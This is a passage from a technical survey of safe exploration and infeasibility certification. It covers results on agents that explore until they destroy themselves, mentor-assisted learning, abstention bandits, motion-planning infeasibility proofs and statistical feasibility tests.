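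The theorem assumes that the agent's true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. Under the No Heaven assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which the event happens or such situations stop making up a positive fraction of all time steps.

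If the event is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses all recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a robot that could no longer fall down stairs or drive into a river would have lost much of its ability to act. They exempt a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

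#### The proof

Suppose a robot keeps returning to the top of a staircase but jumps off only five times. Imagine a world identical to the real one except that a sixth jump brings the maximum reward forever. This world is computable because a program can count jumps. The robot never makes the sixth jump, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. But in the imagined world, the best available value is 1 whenever the robot is at the top of the stairs, and the No Heaven assumption keeps the robot's actual value below that. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal.

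An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each jump destroys the robot with probability at least ε, it survives N jumps with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

The No Heaven assumption is necessary because an agent that already gets the maximum reward could stop exploring. The theorem's conclusion still holds without it for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which the paper lists as the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal.

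#### Why the theorem reaches beyond finite models

In a finite MDP where each action always has the same result, an agent can learn the whole environment by trying each action once in each state. But if the environment could be any computable one, no number of failed attempts proves that an action will always fail, because the rules may change at the next attempt. The proof doesn't use a list of states, so it also covers environments that the agent can observe only in part. Cohen and colleagues chose this setting because the real world isn't a fully observable finite MDP. They wanted to rule out that the problem comes from a simplified model and will go away as AI advances.

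#### Does anyone need this kind of optimality?

An obvious objection is that no sensible agent would try to be optimal in every computable environment. People don't repeatedly jump off roofs to check whether the result will change. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never safely find out. The paper largely accepts the objection and concludes that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous environment.

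It also shows how a reasonable agent can stop exploring. Suppose one action always earns 0.5. A second earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that it will always earn 0 rises to about 99%. Another try would then lower the expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.455, so an agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs stops trying the second action.

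The theorem does not apply to that agent, but the agent's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs. If it had given more weight to late payoffs, it would have kept trying for longer.

The theorem also can't show that an agent will come to harm during a mission of any fixed length, because asymptotic optimality only concerns the limit. An agent can avoid all risks for a million steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

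### When to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives negative results for a simpler problem where the learner can always decline to act. Suppose a delivery drone has a flight policy that works well in ordinary weather. Each day it observes the weather x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it stays on the ground, receives a reward of 0, and learns nothing about how the flight would have gone. If it commits, it follows the flight policy and receives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss.

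Ordinary weather is x = 0, where flying has a positive reward. The distance ‖x‖ measures how unusual the weather is, and the reward for flying changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is the total reward lost compared with making the better choice every day. The drone succeeds if its average daily regret goes to zero as the number of days T grows.

#### Why caution is necessary

Standard algorithms for this kind of problem begin by trying every action at least once, whatever the input. Suppose the average distance of the inputs from zero is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often. Then there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits on the first day has infinite expected regret.

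The proof uses the reward 1 − L‖x‖. The expected loss on the first day is infinite because it is at least L times the average distance from the origin, minus 1, and that average is infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of days first, or committing with a fixed probability, doesn't help. The theorem doesn't apply to a Gaussian distribution because the average distance is finite.

#### Why caution is not always enough

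Now suppose that every input is at distance T from zero, so that a longer run also means stranger weather. No algorithm can then guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. The proof is the two-worlds argument with numbers attached. In one world, flying always earns 1, and in the other it earns 1 − L‖x‖. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, staying on the ground throughout costs 1,000 in the good world, and a single flight costs 999 in the bad one. Since the drone learns nothing before its first flight, the probability that it ever flies is the same in both worlds. In one of them, its expected regret must be at least about 500, or half a unit per day, and this average doesn't shrink for larger T. (The published proof multiplies its final bound by a probability that can be zero, but the bound holds without that factor.)

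The result depends on the inputs moving farther away as T grows. If their distribution is fixed, Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm that succeeds:

1. Divide the input space into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. Always abstain in cubes that lie entirely farther than ln T from zero.
3. In every other cube, commit until even an optimistic estimate of the average reward is negative, and then abstain there permanently.

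The expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise level. The first part is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward the drone may lose by never flying outside it. Ignoring logarithms, halving the average of the first part takes 8 times as many days for n = 1 and 128 times as many for n = 5.

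In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, the cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of two input distributions and two reward functions. A standard algorithm did well in three but had very high regret when the inputs came from a Cauchy distribution and the reward was 1 − |x|. For T = 500,000, the cautious algorithm's trusted radius is about 13, so it abstains on about 5% of Cauchy inputs however much it learns.

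This algorithm doesn't meet the strict definition of safe exploration. SafeOpt takes only actions that the data show are safe, but here the drone flies anywhere in the trusted region until the data show that flying is harmful. With L = 1, one of those flights could incur a loss of about 13. The algorithm rules out only losses large enough to dominate the whole run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable for every T, because a long enough run can make up for any of them. The model therefore contains no traps, from which an agent could never recover.

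The algorithm also requires the values of L and the noise level, and an action that is always harmless. Doing nothing is such an action for a drone on the ground, but not for one in mid-air.

### Asking a mentor

A learner with a mentor can get information about dangerous actions without trying them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

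This is much more demanding than a low average risk. A risk of 1/√T per step goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. But over 10,000 steps, that is a 1% risk at each step, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. The paper therefore requires the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

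Under an assumption called local generalization, following the mentor's advice for a similar situation x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L‖x − x′‖. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

To avoid this, the agent also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even when an adversary chooses the inputs. Some very simple rules don't meet this condition. If the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some threshold, an adversary can keep presenting distances near the threshold that the learner can't yet classify. But the agent can still learn such a rule, and the positive result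 still holds, if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any one place.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to reward, in MDPs with infinitely many states, traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting state. It therefore includes the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided. The average regret per step and the rate of questions both go to zero. Total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps when n numbers describe a situation, so halving the average takes about 16 times as many steps for n = 1 and 4,096 times as many for n = 5.

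Cohen and colleagues had earlier proposed an agent called Mentee, which works in any computable environment. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act in its place when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, Mentee did better than the three asymptotically optimal agents and better than its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The mentor acted on about 7% of Mentee's steps.

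Mentee is guaranteed to explore as safely as its mentor, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of its behaviour. Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. In 2019, Kosoy proposed a stricter rule for environments with finitely many states, under which the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. This can lead to near-optimal behaviour if the mentor is always safe and has some chance of choosing the best action.

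A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less. But they doubt that a mentor always can. A person may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as dangerous if an agent proposed it.

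All these results require a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks. Liaw and Plaut object that this may be impractical once many systems are deployed. Two methods from 2026 rely on stored policies instead. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the system switches to a cautious policy prepared in advance whenever its own next action could be unsafe given its uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues assume an initial set of policies that are safe under every sampled model, and these policies stay available throughout learning. Both methods require someone to find a safe policy beforehand.

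### Learning from analogies

An agent can learn about a dangerous situation by first practising in a similar safe one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) uses this idea in an algorithm called ASE for finite MDPs with random and unknown transitions. In the cave example, a rover with a safe replica could find out which world it is in without entering the real cave.

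The designer supplies the analogies by telling the agent, for any two state-action pairs, which next states correspond and setting a limit Δ on the total difference between their probabilities. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is zero. Yang and colleagues argued that safe expansion needs some form of continuity to connect known and unknown choices. An analogy also connects them, but the two choices don't have to be close together.

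The guarantee requires five assumptions:

- The agent starts with a safe set in which it can move freely.
- It can also move freely within the whole region from which a safe return is certain.
- It can travel between states in a reasonable number of steps. This excludes cases where it drifts at random and might take exponentially long to arrive.
- It knows a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ.
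- For any safe action just outside the current safe set, every step of some route back has an analogue inside the set with Δ of at most τ/4.

Practice can rule out bad outcomes because every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. Without this minimum, a fall could have a probability of one in a billion, and no realistic amount of practice would reveal it. With τ = 0.01, a possible outcome has less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 459 tries. If an outcome can't happen on the practice rope, the limit on Δ keeps its probability on the real rope to at most τ/4. This is below the minimum for a possible outcome, so it can't happen there either.

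With probability at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps, although Roderick and colleagues say their bound isn't tight. They tested ASE in a grid world and a platform game, and it reached no unsafe states in either. Three ordinary methods using the same analogies reached an average of 85 to 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world and 83 to 768 in the game.

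The safety guarantee depends on the analogies being right. If there is wind between the towers but none near the ground, practice on the low rope gives the same results as it would if the analogy held, so more practice won't reveal the mistake before the first step onto the high rope.

### Accepting a finite number of failures

Sometimes a designer can tolerate some failures. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) consider a set of machines, each with its own unknown probability of giving a safe result. They show that a learner can discard every unsafe machine after using it a finite number of times on average.

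If only perfect machines are acceptable, the rule is to discard a machine at its first failure. An imperfect machine then lasts 1/(1 − μₙ) uses on average, so one that fails once in a million uses would last about a million.

The more practical version sets a required safety level μ and a tolerance ε. After each use, it updates the ratio

(probability of the results so far if the machine's safety level is μ) / (probability of the same results if it is μ + ε),

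and discards the machine if the ratio reaches 1/α. This is a one-sided form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It discards every machine at or below μ with probability 1, and keeps each machine at or above μ + ε forever with probability at least 1 − α. The expected number of uses of an unsafe machine is at most

1 + ln(1/α) / D, with D = μ ln(μ/(μ + ε)) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ − ε)).

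For μ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the limit is about 112 uses per unsafe machine. Reducing ε to 0.02 raises the limit to about 910. A designer can reduce failures by accepting a larger α or ε, but will then lose more of the good machines.

Finding the best machine requires a learner to keep trying the others, without limit on the number of trials. Castellano and colleagues avoid this because their learner only needs to decide whether each machine is safe enough. It may discard the best machine by mistake and never try it again.

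The method also requires failures to be survivable. The machines have no states, so a failure affects neither the learner nor the other machines. A manufacturer testing components can use it, but a mission with one rover can't, because the first serious failure ends the mission.

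## Proofs and tests that a task is infeasible

A rover that stops exploring before it reaches its goal may have stopped too early, or the goal may be unreachable. The two-worlds argument can't settle which is true for a particular rover and goal, because it is about the limits of learners in general. To find out, an engineer needs a proof about that specific task or a statistical test with a known error rate.

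### A failed search proves nothing

Many robots plan their movements by random sampling. A typical planner picks random positions for the robot, discards those that collide with something, and links neighbouring positions into a network until a route connects the start to the goal. Such planners are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the running time grows. If no path exists, the planner runs until it is stopped. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) point out in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that a timeout therefore does not guarantee that the task is infeasible.

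Suppose the only way through a wall is a gap that a random sample has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting. A planner that draws 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of missing the gap, and one that draws three million has a 5% chance. An engineer who knew that any gap must be at least this large could treat a failure after three million samples as evidence that no gap exists, but engineers usually don't know the minimum size.

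*Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap* (Sung and Stone, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for a path and a barrier at the same time. It starts with a roadmap, a network of positions in which each link has an estimated probability of being free of collisions. The algorithm finds the most probable path and checks its links. If any are blocked, it finds the most probable cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the start from the goal, and checks whether they are all blocked. Each failure narrows the other search, because any valid cut must include at least one blocked link from every failed path, and any valid path must use at least one open link from every failed cut. The roadmap is finite, so one of the searches must succeed.

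However, a cut proves only that this roadmap contains no route. The robot may still have a route through positions the roadmap leaves out, and Sung and Stone leave the proof for continuous space to other methods.

In safe exploration, too, the pessimistic set alone doesn't show which goals are impossible. When SafeOpt or SageDynX stops, every goal outside that set is "not yet certified safe". Some of those goals are impossible, and others are possible but the data can't show it. To certify that a goal is impossible, the engineer needs the optimistic set.

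### The optimistic set as a certificate

As before, Fₙ is the set of models compatible with the data after n measurements, and f* is the true one. For each model f, let R(f) contain everything the system could reach safely if f were true. The optimistic set is the union of all these regions:

Oₙ = ∪ R(f), over all f in Fₙ.

If Fₙ contains f*, then the optimistic set Oₙ contains R(f*), so no safe policy can reach a goal outside Oₙ. With a well-calibrated model, the probability that Fₙ contains f* after every measurement is at least 1 − δ. If the system certifies a goal as infeasible only when the goal is outside Oₙ, the probability that it ever issues a false certificate is therefore at most δ. This bound doesn't depend on how the system collects its data, so the system can stay inside the pessimistic set throughout.

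The optimistic sets of GoOSE and SageDynX don't quite provide this certificate, because their tolerance ε can exclude options that might still be safe. A strict certificate requires ε = 0.

δ limits how often the system certifies a feasible task as infeasible, not the share of its infeasibility certificates that are false. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 tasks are feasible and 10 are not. With δ = 0.01, the system may issue about 10 false certificates and can issue at most 10 true ones, so about half or more of its certificates may be false.

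### Beyond 1.8 in the one-dimensional example

In the one-dimensional rover example, the certified boundary approached x = 1.8. The reading there is 0.1, and the rover allows for an error of 0.1, so the true margin is at most 0.2. Can the rover rule out a goal at x = 3?

It can't if it knows only a Lipschitz constant of 1. The margin could rise by 1 per unit of distance, so all the rover can conclude is

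g(x) ≤ 0.2 + (x − 1.8),

which allows a margin of up to 1.4 at x = 3. The bound gets looser with distance, so the rover can't rule out any goal.

A learner that stays safe and knows only a Lipschitz constant can never certify that a goal is infeasible, however good its data from safe ground. The absolute value |g| equals the true function g wherever the ground is safe, satisfies the same Lipschitz constant, and is never negative. A rover that visits only safe ground therefore gets the same readings under g and |g|, but under |g| every goal is safe. A reading of −0.5 at x = 3 would show that everything within 0.4 of that point is unsafe, but the rover would have to be on unsafe ground to take it.

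A bound on the RKHS norm can be more informative. Under the squared exponential kernel, such a bound excludes |g|, because |g| has a kink where g crosses zero and any function with a kink has an infinite norm.

Now suppose the rover also knows that the slope of g is at most −0.25 everywhere, perhaps because the hillside gets steadily steeper. Then

g(x) ≤ 0.2 − 0.25(x − 1.8),

which reaches zero at x = 2.6. Every point beyond 2.6 is unsafe.

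| Goal | True margin | Highest margin compatible with the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.175 | Safe, but not certified |
| 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.025 | Infeasible, but not certified |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Certified infeasible |

More accurate readings narrow the undecided stretch. With an error allowance of ε, the safe boundary is at 2 − 2ε, the margin there is at most 2ε, and the rover can rule out everything beyond 2 + 6ε. With an allowance of 0.01, this limit would fall to 2.06, and the rover could certify that the goal at 2.5 is infeasible.

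The slope bound doesn't have to hold all the way to the goal. If it holds only up to x = 2.7, the stretch between 2.6 and 2.7 is still certified unsafe. A rover that has to drive across that stretch can't reach anything beyond it, even if the ground there is safe.

### The largest set that can be kept safe

If engineers know the limits and the dynamics exactly, Fₙ contains only the true model, and proving infeasibility becomes a matter of computation. The first step is to find the largest set of states from which the system can respect the limits forever, which control theorists call the viability kernel. For a finite model with known results, the procedure is simple:

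1. Start with every state that respects the limits.
2. Delete each state in which every action leads outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

If this deletes the starting state, no policy can keep the system safe. If it deletes the goal, or every route to the goal, no policy can reach the goal and stay safe afterwards.

A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is 30 metres from a wall at that speed, it is outside the kernel, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Any task that requires it to pass through that state is infeasible.

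Engineers often have to approximate the kernel. A smaller set that the system can stay in, such as one certified with a Lyapunov function, is enough to prove safety, but proving infeasibility requires a set certain to contain the whole kernel. SEE, the method of Yang and colleagues, calculates a smaller set by assuming the worst possible next state. Replacing the maximum over next states in its equation with a minimum would give a larger one that contains the kernel. If every action in the starting state still had a positive value, a violation would be unavoidable under every model on SEE's lists.

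### Certificates that an independent program can check

In classical planning, a branch of AI, the states are finite in number and every action has a known result. A planner can prove a task unsolvable by exploring every state it can reach, but the user then has to trust that the planner has no bugs. In 2017, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed certificates that a separate program can check. One such certificate is a set of states with three properties:

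- It contains the starting state.
- It contains no goal state.
- Every action available in one of its states leads to another of its states.

The system starts in the set and can never leave it, so it never reaches a goal. The checker only has to verify these properties, not how the planner found the set, so a correct checker will reject any false certificate that a planner mistake produces.

One example is the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 tray. If tiles 14 and 15 are swapped in an otherwise solved puzzle, the player can reach more than 10 trillion arrangements, but none of them is the solution. The proof uses a sum: the number of pairs of tiles that are in the wrong order, reading row by row, plus the number of the row that contains the gap. A sideways move changes neither number. A vertical move takes a tile past three others, which changes the count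 of pairs by an odd number, and moves the gap by one row, so the sum changes by an even number. The sum is 5 in the starting position, so it stays odd, but it is 4 in the solved puzzle. The set of arrangements with an odd sum is therefore a certificate that the puzzle can't be solved, because it contains the starting position, no move leaves it, and the solution is outside it.

This description of the set is short. A list of 10 trillion arrangements would be useless as a certificate, so a practical format has to describe large sets compactly and let the checker test the three properties quickly.

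A safe set needs only one action in each state that keeps the system inside the set, because the system can choose that action, whereas an unsolvability certificate needs every action to stay inside. Both apply only to the model, so a sliding-tile puzzle certified as unsolvable can still be solved by lifting out the tiles, which the model doesn't include as an action.

### Proofs for robot arms

A robot arm moves continuously, so a planner can't list all its states. Engineers describe its position as a point in configuration space, which has one dimension for each joint, or degree of freedom (DoF). An obstacle such as a table corresponds to a region of this space, containing every combination of joint angles at which the arm would touch the table.

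The proof that no path exists uses a barrier, as in the rover example. If a closed surface lies entirely inside the obstacle region and separates the start from the goal, every path between them must cross it and therefore collide with an obstacle. Such a surface is hard to find in five or six dimensions.

#### Learning the surface

Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, look for a function M that is zero on the surface and has opposite signs at the start and the goal. Their method runs alongside an ordinary planner:

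1. Divide the planner's samples into those it can connect to the start (or the goal) and all the others.
2. Train a classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the two groups. Its decision boundary is the candidate surface.
3. Triangulate the surface. The algorithm divides the space into small cells, follows the surface from one cell to the next, and calculates where it crosses the cells' edges.
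4. Check every crossing point for collisions. If all of them are in collision, the proof is finished. If some are free, return them to the planner and train the classifier again.

Given enough time, the combined method finds either a path or a proof that none exists. In an earlier version, triangulation and checking took over 95% of the running time. Li and Dantam moved both to a graphics processor, where they ran about 100 times faster on one 5-DoF problem. Two 5-DoF problems took an average of 8 and 22 seconds over 30 trials each, and two 6-DoF problems took about 58 seconds. Li and Dantam expect more powerful processors to make 7-DoF proofs practical, but didn't test this.

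The method covers only collisions, so it can't prove that a motor is too weak or that a car can't brake in time. It also checks the surface only at closely spaced points, so it could miss a passage narrower than the spacing. An older method by McCarthy and colleagues avoids this by building its barrier from balls that lie entirely inside the obstacle region, but according to Li and Dantam it works in at most three dimensions.

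The proof can also be wrong if the model of the robot is larger than the robot, because the robot may fit through a gap that blocks the model. Li and Dantam represent the arm as a group of spheres, which they describe in one place as enclosing the robot and in another as inscribed in it. For a proof of infeasibility, the spheres should be inscribed, because if a model smaller than the robot can't get through, the robot can't either.

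#### Filling in a grid

Thomas and colleagues use a simpler method that divides the configuration space into a grid and initially marks every cell as free. The algorithm then samples cells at random, marks those where the robot would collide, and checks whether the marked cells separate the start from the goal. It doesn't have to find every obstacle, only enough colliding cells to separate the two.

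The algorithm avoids most of the work by skipping joint combinations that are certain to collide. If the second link of an arm hits something, changing the angles of later joints won't help, so the algorithm marks all those combinations without checking them. For one 4-DoF arm, checking every cell of a grid with 10-degree steps took 58 minutes, while the sampling method proved infeasibility in 0.6 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

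The grid's size limits the method. Halving the step multiplies the number of cells by 32 for a 5-DoF arm, and a 5-degree grid for such an arm has almost two billion cells. The two 5-DoF problems took 6 and 19 seconds with 10-degree steps but 256 and 364 seconds with 5-degree steps. Thomas and colleagues extended the method to 6-DoF and 7-DoF robots and report experiments with them.

A coarse grid can make a blocked route look open or miss a real passage. In an example with a two-link arm, 10-degree steps preserved the barrier, while 30-degree steps opened a false path through it. Thomas and colleagues therefore require that no step move any part of the robot farther than the thickness of the thinnest obstacle or the width of the narrowest gap between obstacles. They estimate the largest permissible step by sampling. In one test the estimate was 7.54 degrees, while a slower numerical calculation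 gave 6.97, so the estimate wasn't conservative. The gap condition also seems too weak for thick robots. An arm 9 centimetres wide has only 1 centimetre to spare in a 10-centimetre gap, so a grid that meets the condition could still miss the passage.

#### Reports that say what to change

A proof of infeasibility is more useful if it shows the engineer what to move. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the boundary of the obstacle region instead of learning a surface inside it. They begin where the straight line from start to goal enters and leaves the obstacle region, since this line must cross any barrier. At each traced point, the algorithm records the obstacle closest to the robot. If the traced boundary separates the start from the goal, the algorithm reports the obstacles that form it.

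In one test, a robot under a table had to reach a position above it, and the table was the main obstacle. In another, an arm had to push a block through a slot, but a ball was in the way. Repeatedly removing the listed obstacles and rerunning the analysis eventually produces a feasible task, but the list may be longer than necessary. In the paper's two-joint example, the report lists two round obstacles, although removing either one would be enough.

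| Method | 4 DoF | 5 DoF | 6 DoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Dantam | Not tested | 8–22 s | 58–59 s |
| Thomas and colleagues, 10-degree steps | 0.6–28 s | 6–19 s | Needs the extended method |
| Rath and colleagues | 3–7 s | 82–261 s | Runs out of memory |

The methods were tested on different problems and computers, so the table doesn't show which is fastest. Rath and colleagues report that their method is about twice as fast as Li and Dantam's on 5-DoF problems, but they compared it with their own reimplementation of the 2023 version, which predates the move to graphics processors.

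Their certificate also depends on the resolution. With a coarse setting of 0.3, the algorithm closed a narrow passage in a test example and reported infeasibility for a task that had a solution. A setting of 0.1 gave the right answer, and they used it in all their robot experiments. For the robot under the table, their rule of thumb gives a maximum of 0.101, only 0.001 above that setting. They haven't yet proved that the rule is sufficient.

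Thomas and colleagues and Rath and colleagues both checked that their test problems were infeasible by running ordinary planners for 30 minutes or more without finding a path. Their methods are meant to replace this same kind of evidence. It makes false certificates unlikely in these tests but can't rule them out.

### Testing feasibility with noisy trials

When the limits are unknown and every measurement is noisy, an engineer can still test whether any action meets them. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, study this for linear limits. An action x is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. Each trial returns m scores, such as measures of kidney function, equal to Ax plus noise, where A is an unknown matrix. After subtracting the required levels, the two hypotheses are:

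- Feasible: some action x has Ax ≥ 0, so that it meets every limit on average.
- Infeasible: every action has at least one average score below zero.

Let Γ = maxₓ minᵢ (Ax)ᵢ be the highest value the worst score can reach. The task is infeasible exactly when Γ is negative. When Γ is positive, it serves as the safety margin ζ.

#### How the test works

The test maintains a set of plausible matrices that contains the true A throughout with high probability. In each round it does the following:

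1. Find the action whose worst score is highest under the most favourable plausible matrix, and note which limit produces that worst score.
2. Try the action, and add the measured score for that limit to a running total T.
3. Stop if T is farther from zero than a boundary B. Report "feasible" if T is positive and "infeasible" if it is negative.

The boundary after t trials has two parts. One adds up the uncertainty in A for each action tried so far. The other allows for noise:

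√(4t · ln(22 · max(ln t, 1) / δ)).

With δ = 0.1, this noise allowance is about 171 after 1,000 trials with noise of standard deviation 1. A conventional test run only once would need an allowance of about 62. The larger allowance lets the engineer check the total after every trial without raising the error rate.

If the task is feasible, the chosen actions are good enough on average that T stays above tΓ − B, so it can't fall below −B and trigger the wrong verdict. If the task is infeasible, T stays below −t|Γ| + B, so it can't rise above B. Each bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most δ.

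The set of plausible matrices also provides the optimistic-set certificate directly. If the worst score found in step 1 is negative, no plausible matrix allows a feasible action, and the engineer can report infeasibility at once. The engineer can also report feasibility early if some action meets every limit under every plausible matrix. In simulations, this early check typically cut the number of trials for feasible tasks to less than a tenth.

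#### How the cost grows

The evidence in T grows in proportion to t|Γ|, while the boundary grows roughly like d√t, so the evidence crosses the boundary when t is around d²/Γ². With d = 10 and ignoring logarithms, that is 2,500 trials for a margin |Γ| of 0.2, 10,000 for 0.1 and 40,000 for 0.05. If Γ is zero, the test may never stop.

The number of limits has little statistical effect, because it enters only through a logarithm, but it greatly affects computing time. Step 1 is NP-hard even with a single limit. Gangrade and colleagues simplified the set of plausible matrices so the program had to examine only (2d)ᵐ of them. For d = 10, that is 400 matrices with two limits but about 10 trillion with ten.

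They also prove that for some feasible tasks, any reliable test needs at least on the order of d/Γ² trials. If only one of d basic actions is any good, a tester that doesn't know which one has to search through them. Earlier analyses did not account for these search trials because they covered only the limit as δ approaches zero, where the trials needed for near-certainty outnumber those needed for searching.

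The exact figures in these bounds are not useful for planning. For d = 10, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 9 trials and the explicit upper bound is about 1.7 billion. Gangrade and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants. In their simulations, with two limits and up to 10 dimensions, the test gave no wrong answers in 50 runs of each setting, although δ = 0.1 allowed for about five per setting. They take this as a sign that the boundary is wider than necessary.

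Even so, testing feasibility should usually take fewer trials than finding the best feasible action. The number of trials the test needs depends on how far the safest action is from the limits, but the best action often lies at a limit, where it takes many trials to tell whether it is feasible.

### Testing each limit separately

Sometimes an engineer can test one limit at a time. A drug company can measure a compound's solubility without measuring its toxicity or potency. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) consider K options, each with N limits and a performance score. Each test measures one quantity for one option. An option is feasible if its average result for every limit is below ½.

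One violated limit is enough to rule an option out, but accepting it requires checking all N. The number of tests is therefore proportional to

- 1/(μ − ½)² for an infeasible option, where μ is its worst average, and
- the sum of 1/(μ − ½)² over all N limits for a feasible option.

An option with averages of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 for the three limits has a difficulty of 16, while one with an average of 0.25 for all three has a difficulty of 48. Because it isn't known in advance which limit an option violates, the algorithm keeps testing the one that looks most likely to be violated.

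To report that no option is feasible, an algorithm has to find a violation in every one. Cai and Kandasamy prove a lower bound on the average number of tests this takes. For five options, each with a worst average of 0.75, noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 230 tests. If the worst averages are 0.55 instead, it is about 5,700. Here too, the number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

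When the goal is to find the best feasible option, the algorithm can also eliminate an option for poor performance. Cai and Kandasamy tested this with results from a 2013 trial of an arthritis drug, requiring fewer than 50% of patients to have an adverse event and fewer than 25% to have an infection. The 25-milligram dose exceeded the first limit only slightly, at 51.9%, so showing that it was infeasible has a difficulty of about 2,800. Showing that it was less effective than the best feasible dose has a difficulty of only 64, because the difference was clear.

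Of the five options, including a placebo, only the 150-milligram dose met both limits. The placebo failed because 58% of the patients who took it had an adverse event. Without the 150-milligram dose in the trial, the correct verdict would have been that no option was feasible, but the cause would have been a limit on adverse events that even the placebo exceeded.

The algorithm beat every competitor in simulations based on this trial. On one of three artificial problems, which mixed several kinds of bad option, it needed far fewer tests than the others. But when all the better-performing options were infeasible, a method that checked feasibility first needed 58% as many tests as the algorithm did. All of these problems had a feasible option, so they don't show how quickly the algorithm reports that none exists.

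Gangrade and colleagues' method can handle infinitely many actions because a trial of one action gives information about others, but it needs the limits to be linear and measures every limit in each trial. Cai and Kandasamy's method makes no assumption about how the actions are related, so it has to test each one.

### Whether the tests are safe to run

Computing a proof is safe because any collisions happen only inside the computer. The optimistic-set certificate is also safe if the system collects its data inside the pessimistic set. The statistical tests, however, can involve unsafe actions. Gangrade and colleagues' test picks the action that looks best under the most favourable assumptions, without requiring it to be safe. If the infeasibility hypothesis is true, every available action, and therefore every trial, breaks some limit on average.

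Slightly infeasible tasks can do the most harm in total. When a task is infeasible, each trial exceeds some limit by at least |Γ| on average, and the test needs around d²/Γ² trials, so the total excess is around d²/|Γ|. With d = 10, halving |Γ| from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the total from about 1,000 to about 2,000.

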